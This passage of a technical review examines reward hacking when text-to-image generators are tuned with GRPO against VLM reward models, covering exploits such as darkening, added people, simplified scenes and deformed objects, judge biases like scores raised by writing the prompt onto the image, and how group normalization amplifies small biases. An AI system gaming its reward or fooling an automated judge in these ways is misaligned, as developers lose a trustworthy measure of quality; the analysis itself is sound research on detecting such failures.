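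Ma and colleagues, who developed HPSv3, reported a more favourable result. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO, and found more natural colours, fewer distortions and less reward hacking with HPSv3 than with three older scorers. The later exploits don't refute this finding, because it only compares HPSv3 with those scorers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also a much weaker generator than the ones in the later work. It has more room for real improvement, so its images may keep improving with the score for longer.

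### ORM: plain scenes and deformed objects

UnifiedReward and HPSv3 reward visual appeal as well as prompt following, but ORM (outcome reward model) is a VLM fine-tuned to judge only whether an image matches its prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* used ORM to train Janus-Pro, a DeepSeek image generator that builds a picture token by token, for three epochs, or about 3,000 steps. The ORM reward rose steadily, but scores clearly fell on HPSv2, on an aesthetic predictor, and on DeQA, a VLM-based measure of image quality. PickScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent upward trend.

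The images became simple scenes built around the requested objects. Many also had structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers found defects of this kind under every reward they tried.

Here too some benchmark scores went up. WISE tests whether a generator can draw on world knowledge, and GPT-4o marks the images.

| Janus-Pro on WISE | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
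|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, before tuning | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, tuned on ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |
| 7B, before tuning | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, tuned on ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |

On a second benchmark, LLM4LLM, two fine-tuned judges also scored the smaller generator higher after training, on both perception and correspondence with the prompt. So the images' looks and realism had improved according to one set of automatic judges but declined according to another.

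General leniency in GPT-4o doesn't explain this, because its realism score for the larger generator fell from 0.547 to 0.475 after that generator was trained on HPSv2. The generator's initial quality may matter more. The 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro is weak, and a plain picture of a recognizable cow may well look more realistic than what it drew before training. The much smaller gain in realism for the 7-billion-parameter version is consistent with this explanation. Preference and aesthetic scorers may give an image a lower score merely because its background is plain, so a falling aesthetic score doesn't necessarily mean that the objects are malformed.

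It is also unclear whether training on ORM caused the deformed objects. The paper's artifact detector, a VLM prompted to look for artifacts, showed no meaningful improvement during training under any of the existing rewards. Training on ORM evidently did not remove the defects, but this does not show that it caused them. The main set of example images does not show this either, because it compares ORM training with ORM training plus an artifact penalty and omits the untuned generator. The defects are an exploit in the strict sense only if they help raise the reward, perhaps because a duplicated object is easier to recognize. If they don't, ORM is failing to penalize them, and the generator has had no reason to remove them.

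### VisionReward: no known exploit

No generator is known to have exploited VisionReward in training. That doesn't show the model is safe, because it hasn't been tested. HPSv3 also looked sound in its developers' own 300-iteration run, but later work by others found that training with it led generators to add people and ignore instructions.

A generator might exploit VisionReward's list of yes/no questions by satisfying whichever heavily weighted ones are easiest and neglecting the rest. The closest thing to a test is the run in which Kao and colleagues trained on their own reward, a weighted sum over 20 written rules. But they used the VLM's probability of "yes" for each rule, while VisionReward uses only the answer, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other without further evidence.

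### Four kinds of exploit

The reported exploits fall into four groups: style drift, added content, simplification and structural defects. Each has a counterpart under rewards that don't use a VLM. For example, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on GenEval alone led to simplified compositions with missing backgrounds.

| Kind of exploit | With VLM reward models | With other rewards |
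|---|---|---|
| Style drift | Unnatural darkness (UnifiedReward); oversaturation (HPSv3) | Oversaturation (HPSv2); drift towards animation (diffusion-based reward model) |
| Added content | Unrequested people (HPSv3) | Unrequested people (diffusion-based reward model) |
| Simplification | Plain scenes around the requested objects (ORM) | Missing backgrounds (GenEval); lettering that crowds out the picture (text-rendering reward) |
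| Structural defects | Deformed and duplicated objects (ORM); spurious fine texture (HPSv3's gradients) | Deformed and duplicated objects (HPSv2, object detector) |

The groups overlap somewhat. The cases where HPSv3-trained policies ignored instructions could go in more than one row, because losing the black-and-white look changes the style and leaving out a requested object simplifies the image.

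What a reward measures seems to predict the exploit better than whether a VLM computes the reward. Style drift and added people appear under rewards trained on preferences, which can give credit for attractive features that nobody requested. Simplification appears under rewards that check for particular content. These rewards give no credit for a background, and a cluttered one may make the requested objects harder to recognize. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* makes much the same distinction, with preference rewards leading to recurring styles, colours and templates, and checkable rewards leading to missing backgrounds and repeated structures. Structural defects appear under both kinds of reward, which fits the suspicion that they often persist because both kinds fail to detect them, not because they raise the score.

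Researchers found nearly all of these exploits by looking at pictures, so the list probably leans towards conspicuous ones. A dark cast over every image or a stranger behind a snowball is easy to spot in a small set of samples, but researchers could miss that a generator had learned to get small counts slightly wrong or to give every face the same features.

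## Which defects do the reward models miss in fixed images?

A training run shows which images a reward model encourages, but not always why. For example, the deformed objects that Janus-Pro drew under ORM may have raised the reward or simply not lowered it. Researchers can distinguish these cases without training a generator by comparing the reward model's scores for two images for the same prompt, one with defects and one without.

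### Broken objects

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* includes such a test, with 202 pairs of images. In each pair, people judged one image to have artifacts and the other to be free of them. The accuracy in the last column counts a tie as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Built on | Sound image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
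| HPSv2 | CLIP | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Grounding DINO | Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| DeQA | VLM | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| ORM | VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| UnifiedReward | VLM | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |

ImageReward, one of the older scorers, does best. It uses BLIP, a pre-VLM network that lets image and text features interact before it produces a score. Its lead over UnifiedReward is too small to mean much with 202 pairs. HPSv2 and DeQA are no better than guessing, and the aesthetic predictor is slightly worse, so it may tend to score the broken images higher.

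UnifiedReward and ImageReward have similar accuracies, but UnifiedReward gives both images the same score in 92 pairs. When its scores differ, it is right 78% of the time, against 68% for ImageReward. Some of the ties may come from rounding, because UnifiedReward writes its score as text.

ORM's ties have another cause. It scores only whether the image matches the prompt, and a deformed table can still match a prompt for a table, so a tie is often correct by that criterion. In two of the four pairs that the paper prints, ORM gave both images the maximum of 1.0, and in a third it gave both 0. The criterion less easily explains the fourth pair, for the prompt of a handbag to the left of a toaster, where ORM gave the sound image 0.60 and the defective one 1.0.

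When images with and without a defect tie, the reward doesn't penalize the defect, so it can spread if it tends to occur with something that raises the score. Suppose GRPO draws eight images for a prompt, and the reward model gives 4 to the four with a large central object and 3 to the rest. Three of the large objects and one of the small ones are deformed. The advantages are +1 for the images with large objects and −1 for those with small ones, so the four deformed images have an average advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the four undeformed ones −0.5. The update makes deformed images more likely, even though no image scored higher for being deformed. If deformities were equally common among large and small objects, both averages would be zero, and the reward would make deformed images neither more nor less likely.

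UnifiedReward looks safer than ORM here, since it penalizes the defect in 86 pairs and rewards it in only 24. None of the paper's training runs used UnifiedReward as a reward, so it is unknown whether these penalties would be enough to suppress broken objects in training. The test does not include HPSv3 or VisionReward.

### Accuracy on images from recent generators

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on more than structural defects. It includes 1,000 pairs of images generated from text prompts by recent models, ranging from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image and Imagen 4. Three annotators compared each pair without knowing which model had made which image, and Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. The annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the remaining pairs, so ambiguity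 explains little of the reward models' error.

Two later reward models have also been evaluated on the test, where random guessing would score 50%. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM to write a critique before scoring. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter VLM to write weighted criteria for each prompt and then score both images on them.

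| Judge | Type | Accuracy on text-to-image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP, trained on preferences | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, trained on preferences | 54.7% |
| PickScore | CLIP, trained on preferences | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward (7B) | VLM, trained on preferences | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | VLM, trained on preferences | 60.2% |
| RationalRewards (8B) | VLM, trained to critique first | 64.2% |
| RubricRM (9B) | VLM, trained to write criteria first | 72.0% |
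| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLM, prompted only | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VLM, prompted only | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | VLM, prompted only | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VLM, prompted only | 74.4% |

UnifiedReward and HPSv3 are barely ahead of PickScore, and both disagree with people on about two pairs in five. Kao and colleagues measured HPSv3's accuracy at 74.0% on its own test set and 59.4% on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues suggest that several reward models were trained on images from older generators and judge images from newer ones less well. That is plausible, but the benchmark is also harder by design, so the newer generators can't explain the whole drop.

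The benchmark's difficulty comes from how Hu and colleagues filtered the image pairs before any annotator saw them. Nine VLM judges compared the two images in both orders, and if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed, Hu and colleagues discarded the pair as too easy to be informative. Most such pairs probably are too easy, but the filter also removed any pair where all nine VLMs preferred an image that people would reject. The benchmark therefore understates accuracy on ordinary pairs and leaves out the errors that VLMs share most widely. A generator that exploits one VLM and then fools a second would be relying on those shared errors.

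The overall figures also overstate how well the judges would do in GRPO, because every image in a GRPO group comes from the same generator and judges do worse on such pairs. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Hu and colleagues give this breakdown only for the strongest judges, so the size of the drop for UnifiedReward and HPSv3 is unknown.

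All the prompted VLMs in the table saw both images at once. Scoring one image at a time, as a pointwise reward does, produces many ties. Kao and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring this way, gave the preferred image a higher score in only 26.5% of the benchmark's pairs. The figure rises to 58.0% when ties count as half, so 63% of the pairs must have been ties. The same calculation gives 51% for Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model. The ties in the artifact test are therefore not specific to broken objects or to UnifiedReward.

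### Why a good average is no guarantee

ImageReward ranks first in the artifact test but has the lowest accuracy of the trained reward models in the benchmark table. Average accuracy over many kinds of pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how well a model detects one particular defect. It is an even worse predictor of how well the model will judge the images a generator produces during training, because training changes which images the model has to judge.

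Suppose one image in a thousand has some feature that the reward model overrates. Even if the model misjudges every pair in which that feature appears, its accuracy on a test set with the same mix of images falls by only about 0.2 points. Now train a generator against it. In an idealized run that maximizes the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty, the generator's original distribution $p$ becomes

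$$p^*(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

If the feature adds $\delta$ to the reward and all other images score alike, its share of the output rises from $\epsilon$ to

$$\epsilon^*=\frac{\epsilon\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon\,e^{\delta/\beta}}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.001$, $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the new share is about 96%, so a flaw that barely affects the accuracy figure now appears in nearly every image. Real runs stop well short of this optimum, and GRPO rescales the rewards, but the flaw still becomes more common.

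A judge's accuracy does predict how useful it is when the selection is mild. Hu and colleagues had seven VLM judges each pick the best of eight outputs through a knockout tournament. The judges that were more accurate on the paper's own benchmark also picked outputs that did better on other benchmarks, with a correlation above 0.8. With GPT-5 picking, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%. But picking from eight can't make a rare feature common. Even if a judge always picked an image with a one-in-a-thousand feature when one appeared, the feature's share would rise to only 0.8%, compared with 96% in the idealized training run.

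### Brightness, borders and writing

A more direct way to find a bias is to change one property of an image without changing its content. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* with 500 images from DALL-E 3, divided equally among people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. They generated many of the images from altered prompts so that the match with the original prompt ranged from poor to good. They then asked VLMs to score how well each image followed the original prompt, before and after edits that should not affect the score.

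The table gives the average score over all 500 images, calculated from the results for the five groups.

| Judge | Unedited | Brighter | Gamma changed | Black border | Prompt written on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 1.76 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.76 |
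| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 2.16 |

Every edit raised every judge's average score. Writing the prompt across the picture worked best overall, raising LLaVA's average from 1.34 to 2.16. Brightening the image raised scores much less, by 0.03 to 0.13 points, and some of that increase may be justified, since a brighter image may show an object that was hard to make out before.

Brightness may be the more dangerous bias during training, though, because images in a group already differ in brightness, so GRPO can reinforce the brighter ones from the first step. An image with its whole prompt written across it would rarely appear by chance.

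Beautification had no consistent effect. A filter that smoothed and brightened faces raised the average score from four of the eight judges and lowered it from the other four. The judges that gave lower scores included LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the base VLM for the original UnifiedReward.

The biases persisted when Hwang and colleagues changed the instructions. Brightening raised GPT-4.1-mini's scores by 5.9% under the standard instructions, 5.7% when it reasoned step by step first, and 6.2% when instructed to disregard superficial changes. The biases also persisted when the model compared images in pairs. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets. In four of the five groups, the first set won more often than the second only after they edited the first set.

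These results come from general-purpose VLMs judging only prompt-following, so they don't carry over directly to UnifiedReward or HPSv3. A preference for brighter images fits what Kao and colleagues observed about reward models like HPSv3, but not the UnifiedReward run, in which the images got darker. Either fine-tuning gave UnifiedReward a different preference from these judges, or something other than a simple preference for dark images caused the darkening. Rescoring the same images at several brightness levels with UnifiedReward would show which explanation is right. Hwang and colleagues also did not vary colour saturation, which drifted in the run that used HPSv3's gradients.

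### Does the vision encoder lose the detail?

One proposed explanation for the missed defects is the VLM's vision encoder, which turns an image into the sequence of vectors that the language model receives in place of the pixels. In most VLMs, the encoder was trained, like CLIP, to match images with their captions. Captions describe what is in a picture but seldom mention that a chair has five legs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DRM* that such an encoder keeps the meaning of an image but loses much of its structure and detail. If they are right, preference training on the language model cannot recover what the encoder lost.

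Their alternative is a reward model built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on the reasoning that a network able to draw fine detail must also represent it. The model has about 2 billion parameters and chose the image that people preferred in 74.0% of HPSv3's test pairs, compared with 66.3% for HPSv3's own 2-billion-parameter version and 76.9% for its 7-billion-parameter version. The larger version's score fits the explanation poorly, because the two sizes of Qwen2-VL behind HPSv3 have vision encoders of the same size. The 10.6-point gain therefore comes mainly from a larger language model making better use of the encoder's output.

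The paper's other experiments don't settle the matter. Starting from random weights instead of the trained generator cut accuracy from 71.9% to 59.3% after one epoch. This shows that learning to generate images helps a model judge them, but not that learning from captions destroys detail. Training on images 512 pixels wide instead of 256 raised accuracy from 71.9% to 74.0%, so fine detail probably matters somewhat. But all of these are accuracies on general preferences, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their model notices a broken object that a VLM misses.

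The artifact test offers more direct evidence, which points away from the encoder as the cause. The researchers optimized the prompt that asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B about artifacts, without changing the model's weights, and called the result ArtifactReward. It scored the sound image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. UnifiedReward, which also comes in a version built on that VLM, did so in 86. The researchers tuned the prompt on about 200 curated images of the same kind, so the 161 may overstate how well it works in general. Even so, much of the information about these defects must get through the encoder, and a reward model that misses them has probably not learned to use that information. The encoder may still be at fault in some of the 39 pairs that ArtifactReward got wrong.

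## What happens when the reward model must rank nearly identical images?

In GRPO, every image in a group comes from the same generator and prompt, so the reward model often ranks images that barely differ. Wang and colleagues blame this for the images that darkened under UnifiedReward. They report that UnifiedReward and HPSv2 often give the images in a group almost the same score. GRPO then turns the tiny gaps into large advantages, which they call illusory because they reflect no real difference in quality. Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with the results of pairwise comparisons.

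Close scores are more likely because the eight images for a prompt all start from the same initial noise and differ only through the noise that training adds during denoising.

### From tiny gaps to full-sized advantages

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and let $\Delta_i = R(x_0^i,c)-\mu$ be the gap between image $i$ and the mean. The advantage is then $\Delta_i/\sigma$. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for one group is

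$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\Delta_i}{\sigma}\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t^i=\frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Delta_i\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t^i .$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ can give tiny score differences as much weight as large ones. Scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.51 and 3.52 have a standard deviation of about 0.0071, and dividing each score's difference from the mean by it gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4 give the same advantages, although their standard deviation is a hundred times larger.

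Dividing by $\sigma$ makes the squared advantages in every group average exactly 1, so four nearly identical images get advantages of the same size as four very different ones. That is too much influence for the nearly identical group, which would have a hundredth of the other group's influence without the division. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$. That would be true if the gaps between scores stayed fixed while $\sigma$ shrank, but $\sigma$ measures those gaps, so they shrink together.

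Dividing by $\sigma$ also weakens the KL penalty relative to the raw score. For a fixed $\sigma$, maximizing $R/\sigma-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is equivalent to maximizing $R-\sigma\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The effective penalty coefficient, $\sigma\beta$, is a hundred times smaller in the group of nearly identical images, where the score is least informative.

The harm depends on whether the tiny score gaps are random or consistently biased. Random errors raise the score of a dark image in one group and a bright one in the next, so over many groups they largely cancel and mainly slow training. Images drift steadily darker only if the reward model consistently scores darker images higher, even slightly.

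Suppose that darkening an image by one standard deviation adds 0.01 to its score, whatever its quality. If differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.7, the correlation between darkness and advantage is only 0.014. If that standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the correlation rises to 0.71, and the pull towards darkness is about fifty times stronger. Without the division, the pull would be equally weak in both groups. So the division can only amplify a bias that UnifiedReward already has, and only if the images still differ in darkness once they have become alike in quality.

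Coarse scores cause a related problem. If seven images score 3.5 and one scores 3.6, the one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 5. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of text models, notes that when a group has only two reward values, the advantages depend only on the share of answers with each value. Such groups are more common when the reward model writes its scores as text. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward model may write "4" for both an image it would place at 3.8 and one it would place at 4.2. They instead average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the VLM gives each, and found that training a reward model with these finer scores improved its agreement with people. A group in which every image gets the same score is harmless by comparison, because all the gaps are zero and the generator learns nothing from it.

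### Evidence for the diagnosis

The evidence from Wang and colleagues' runs is suggestive at best. HPSv2's scores cluster more tightly than UnifiedReward's, and the images tuned on HPSv2 deteriorated sooner, as the theory predicts. But the two reward models also differ in backbone, training data and presumably in their biases, and we can't tell from two cases whether the tighter clustering or one of these other differences caused the earlier deterioration.

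Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach much the same diagnosis in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*. They suggest dropping prompts whose images get nearly equal scores, using more discriminating reward models, or changing the divisor. They tried changing the divisor, using the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each prompt's group. They also raised the gaps to a power above 1, so that large gaps count disproportionately.

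Their reward combined HPSv2.1 with CLIP's measure of prompt fit, so no VLM was involved. FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with ordinary DanceGRPO but was 0.67 with their method. Its style score on UniGenBench++'s short prompts fell from 86.2 to 76.3 with DanceGRPO and to 82.3 with their method. Their method avoided much of the damage but not all of it, which fits the view that the division amplifies a bias that comes from the reward model. But the method changes both the divisor and the exponent, so this comparison doesn't show how much the divisor contributed.

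*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) ran a cleaner test on text, removing only the division by $\sigma$ and training against a Bradley-Terry reward model. Both the quality and the variety of the answers improved. Where the reward was sparse and free of noise, the division made little difference. The paper explains this by splitting the reward variance into a part due to real differences and a part due to noise. When most of the variance is noise, dividing by $\sigma$ scales that noise up to the size of a real signal.

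### Win rates instead of scores

Pref-GRPO keeps the division and changes what goes into it. The reward of image $i$ is its win rate, with UnifiedReward-Think as the judge:

$$w_i=\frac{\text{number of images in the group that image } i \text{ beats}}{G-1}.$$

Wang and colleagues expect an improvement for three reasons. Win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, small errors in the scores don't affect a ranking, and people also find it easier to compare two similar images than to grade each one consistently.

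Comparing images in pairs requires more requests to the judge than scoring them one at a time, because eight images make 28 pairs. In a timing test with four groups of eight images per step, scoring them individually took 32 requests and 3 seconds, and comparing them in pairs took 112 requests and 7 seconds. With 16 images per group, the times were 5 and 22 seconds. These figures cover only the time spent computing the reward, on four H800 GPUs reserved for the judge.

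Pref-GRPO uses both a different kind of reward and a different judge from the run whose images darkened. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control that changed only the kind of reward. They scored every image with UnifiedReward as before, compared the scores in pairs, and trained on the resulting win rates.

| Reward used to tune FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
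| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward's scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think's verdicts | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 23.02 |

The control's images darkened much less, and the researchers conclude that switching from scores to relative comparisons is what mainly stabilizes training. That may be right about the darkening, though the evidence is again a series of sample images, but it is mostly wrong about prompt following. Pref-GRPO gains 5.84 points on UniGenBench over training on raw scores, of which 0.70 came with the switch to win rates and 5.14 with the switch to another judge. On GenEval, the new judge accounts for about three quarters of the gain. The results have no error margins, so the 0.70 could partly be chance.

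### What explains the gain, if GRPO normalizes win rates too?

Four images ranked without ties have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After normalization, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the images were equally good and the judge ranked them at random, the advantages would have the same four values. Win rates can therefore produce illusory advantages just as scores can.

The wider spread of win rates cannot be the explanation either. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Sun and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this with four CLIP scores spaced evenly from 0.366 to 0.369. The scores produce advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342, exactly what a ranking of four images produces.

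Converting the scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.51 and 3.52 into win rates doesn't help either. If a tie counts as half a win for each image, the advantages stay at −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If a tie counts as no win for either, which is how the formula reads, the best image's advantage rises to 1.61.

Ranking does change the spacing between images. With eight images, a single outlier can have an advantage of up to 2.65 when GRPO uses scores, but no more than 1.53 when it uses a ranking without ties. An image with an extremely high score therefore has less influence on the update. This helps if extreme scores are often mistakes, but it throws away information if they are usually right. For this reason, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) argues for keeping continuous scores when the reward model is reliable.

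Rankings may also simply make training more efficient. *GOPO* (2026) replaced raw rewards with ranks when training a small language model, and the model reached a higher average reward than with GRPO on both training and validation prompts. The control run likewise reached a higher UnifiedReward score than the run trained on the scores themselves.

A method that raises a flawed score faster is not obviously safer, but the higher-scoring images were also less dark. Unless the scores come from an early checkpoint, this means that darkening images was not the best way to get a high score, which makes overreaction to small score gaps a more plausible cause of the drift.

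Every comparison produces one winner, so without ties the average win rate in a group is always one half, whatever the images look like. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse such rewards for text models, using GRPO without the division by $\sigma$. They show that training favours answers that beat the others in their group, but it can't raise the group's average reward. GRPO also overweights the win rates by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which is 8/7 for eight images.

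Under Pref-GRPO, the average win rate stays at one half whether the images improve or deteriorate, so the reward curve can't be used to detect deterioration. Monitoring requires something outside the group, such as comparisons with a fixed set of earlier images. Ranking images against each other also sets no limit on how far a judge's bias can move the generator. If a judge always prefers the darker of two otherwise equal images, the darker one wins at every level of brightness, and each update pushes the generator toward still darker images.

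Most of the measured gain came from replacing UnifiedReward with UnifiedReward-Think as the judge. UnifiedReward-Think has had more training, sees both images together and writes out its reasoning. The experiment changes all three at once, so it can't show whether the reasoning itself matters. Each image's reward is also based on seven separate verdicts, which averages out some of the judge's random errors, whereas UnifiedReward scores each image only once.

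### Random errors and consistent ones

To test how mistaken verdicts affect Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues reversed each verdict with a probability of 10% during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92 and the GenEval score from 70.53 to 70.12. Both remained well above the results of training on UnifiedReward's scores.

This result is close to what the arithmetic predicts. An image with a true win rate of $w$ has an expected win rate of

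$$0.9\,w+0.1\,(1-w)=0.1+0.8\,w$$

after the reversals. The image that deserved to win most often still wins most often on average. The reversals add scatter, but they don't favour any kind of image, so they can't produce a drift.

Reward hacking depends on errors that consistently favour one kind of image. If the 10% of verdicts that are wrong all favoured the darker image, the error rate would be the same, but the errors in every group would push the generator toward darker images. A more informative test would introduce such a bias on purpose, train once with scores and once with win rates, and track the brightness of the images in each run. The existing test supports the claim that Pref-GRPO is robust to random errors, but it does not measure robustness to bias.

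### Are VLM judges overconfident about close pairs?

Score compression, where a reward model gives similar images similar scores, is different from overconfidence and may be appropriate. A judge is overconfident if its certainty exceeds its accuracy, for instance if it is right in only 70% of the cases where it gives its answer a 90% probability. A judge whose probabilities match its accuracy is calibrated.

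If a reward model trained on the Bradley-Terry objective scores two images 3.51 and 3.52, the gap means a 50.25% chance that people prefer the second image. GRPO then makes this near-tie look like a clear preference when it divides by $\sigma$. UnifiedReward's written scores don't come from Bradley-Terry training, so the gaps between them can't be converted to probabilities this way.

A win-or-loss verdict also discards the judge's uncertainty, since a 51% preference and a 99% preference both count as one win. Averaging the probabilities instead would preserve that uncertainty, but only until GRPO normalizes the averages. For scores as close as 3.50 to 3.52, the averaged probabilities are almost a linear function of the scores, so dividing by their standard deviation again gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A better-calibrated judge would therefore not be enough while GRPO rescales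 every group to the same spread.

Reward models are less accurate on close pairs. Jin and colleagues compared reward models with human scores from 1 to 5, first on all pairs of images with different human scores and then only on pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

| Judge | All pairs | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, prompted only | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained with their method | 89.6% | 98.9% |
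| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on scores | 74.6% | 84.0% |

They don't report what share of the pairs are close. If half were, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model would rank only about 53% of those correctly, hardly better than guessing, and the trained one about 80%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the human labels, because the ranking is uncertain when annotators' averages differ by half a point or less. Still, the gap between the two large models suggests that training can teach a VLM to make finer distinctions. This agrees with the drop Hu and colleagues found when both images came from the same generator.

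Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, and certainty is measured much less often. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each image was a good picture of its prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. On ImageReward's test pairs, this score agreed with people 56.6% of the time, compared with 66.8% for HPSv3. They also trained the "Yes" probabilities of a smaller Qwen model on human preferences and called this calibration, but reported accuracy, which was 2 percentage points below that of a scalar head.

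Their loss feeds the difference between two "Yes" probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since that difference can't exceed 1, the predicted preference can't exceed 73%, so a model trained this way has to be underconfident about obvious pairs.

*UniJev* (2026) compares confidence with accuracy in multimodal models that make quick decisions. Its 9-billion-parameter model was overconfident on every kind of input when each training example named a single correct answer. When trained on softened labels, which give the other answers some probability, it was underconfident, averaging 75.3% confidence and 79.2% accuracy. With several reinforcement-learning methods, including GRPO, between 69% and 93% of predictions had confidence above 95%. *Honesty Is a Race* cites earlier work in which GRPO's division by $\sigma$ made models overconfident about outcomes that are partly random.

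Most preference data records one winner per pair, and UnifiedReward-Think's last training stage rewards only the right format and the correct verdict. It is therefore reasonable to guess that such judges are overconfident, but this remains unconfirmed because the decisions in *UniJev* were not shown to be choices between generated images. Testing it would require image pairs from a single generator, the judge's probability for each pair, and enough human votes to measure how often people agree with the judge at each level of certainty.

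### Verdicts that depend on the order of the images

Swapping the order of the two images checks the judge indirectly, without human labels. If the judge picks a different image after the swap, its first verdict had no good basis, even if it was stated with confidence.

VLMs often reverse their preference when the images swap positions. *TASTE* (2026) had six open VLMs compare AI-generated graphic designs. Depending on the model, between 44% and 87% of the verdicts depended on the image's position rather than its content. Among Qwen3-VL models, that share fell from 78% at 4 billion parameters to 46% at 32 billion. The six models agreed with the majority of professional designers only 51% to 54% of the time.

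In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), Qwen chose the best image from small sets for culturally specific prompts. It picked the first image 44.8% of the time, where an even spread would give 27.8%, and reordering the images changed its choice on 54% of the prompts. When arbitrary codes replaced the letters labelling the images, it picked the first image 51.8% of the time, and its choice changed with the order on 62.7% of the prompts. In *EditReward* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 55.3% of the time when the better image was on the left and 50.2% when it was on the right.

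Models trained to compare may do better. *AesRM* (2026) found that UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, reversed its preference on 29.9% of the video pairs in one test set and 10.4% in another. This difference suggests that reversals depend as much on the pairs as on the model, and close pairs are probably the most prone to them. None of these studies tested eight images generated from the same initial noise, which may be even harder to rank.

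For Pref-GRPO, order effects act mainly as noise. The judge received each pair in only one order, since the 112 requests for four groups amount to one per pair. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the method with one comparison per unordered pair. An image's place in the list is unrelated to its content, so a preference for the first image can't make the generator's pictures darker, for example. But that preference can still create a lot of spurious advantage. If the pairs were in numerical order, a judge that always chose the first image would give eight images win rates from 1 down to 0 without distinguishing any of them.

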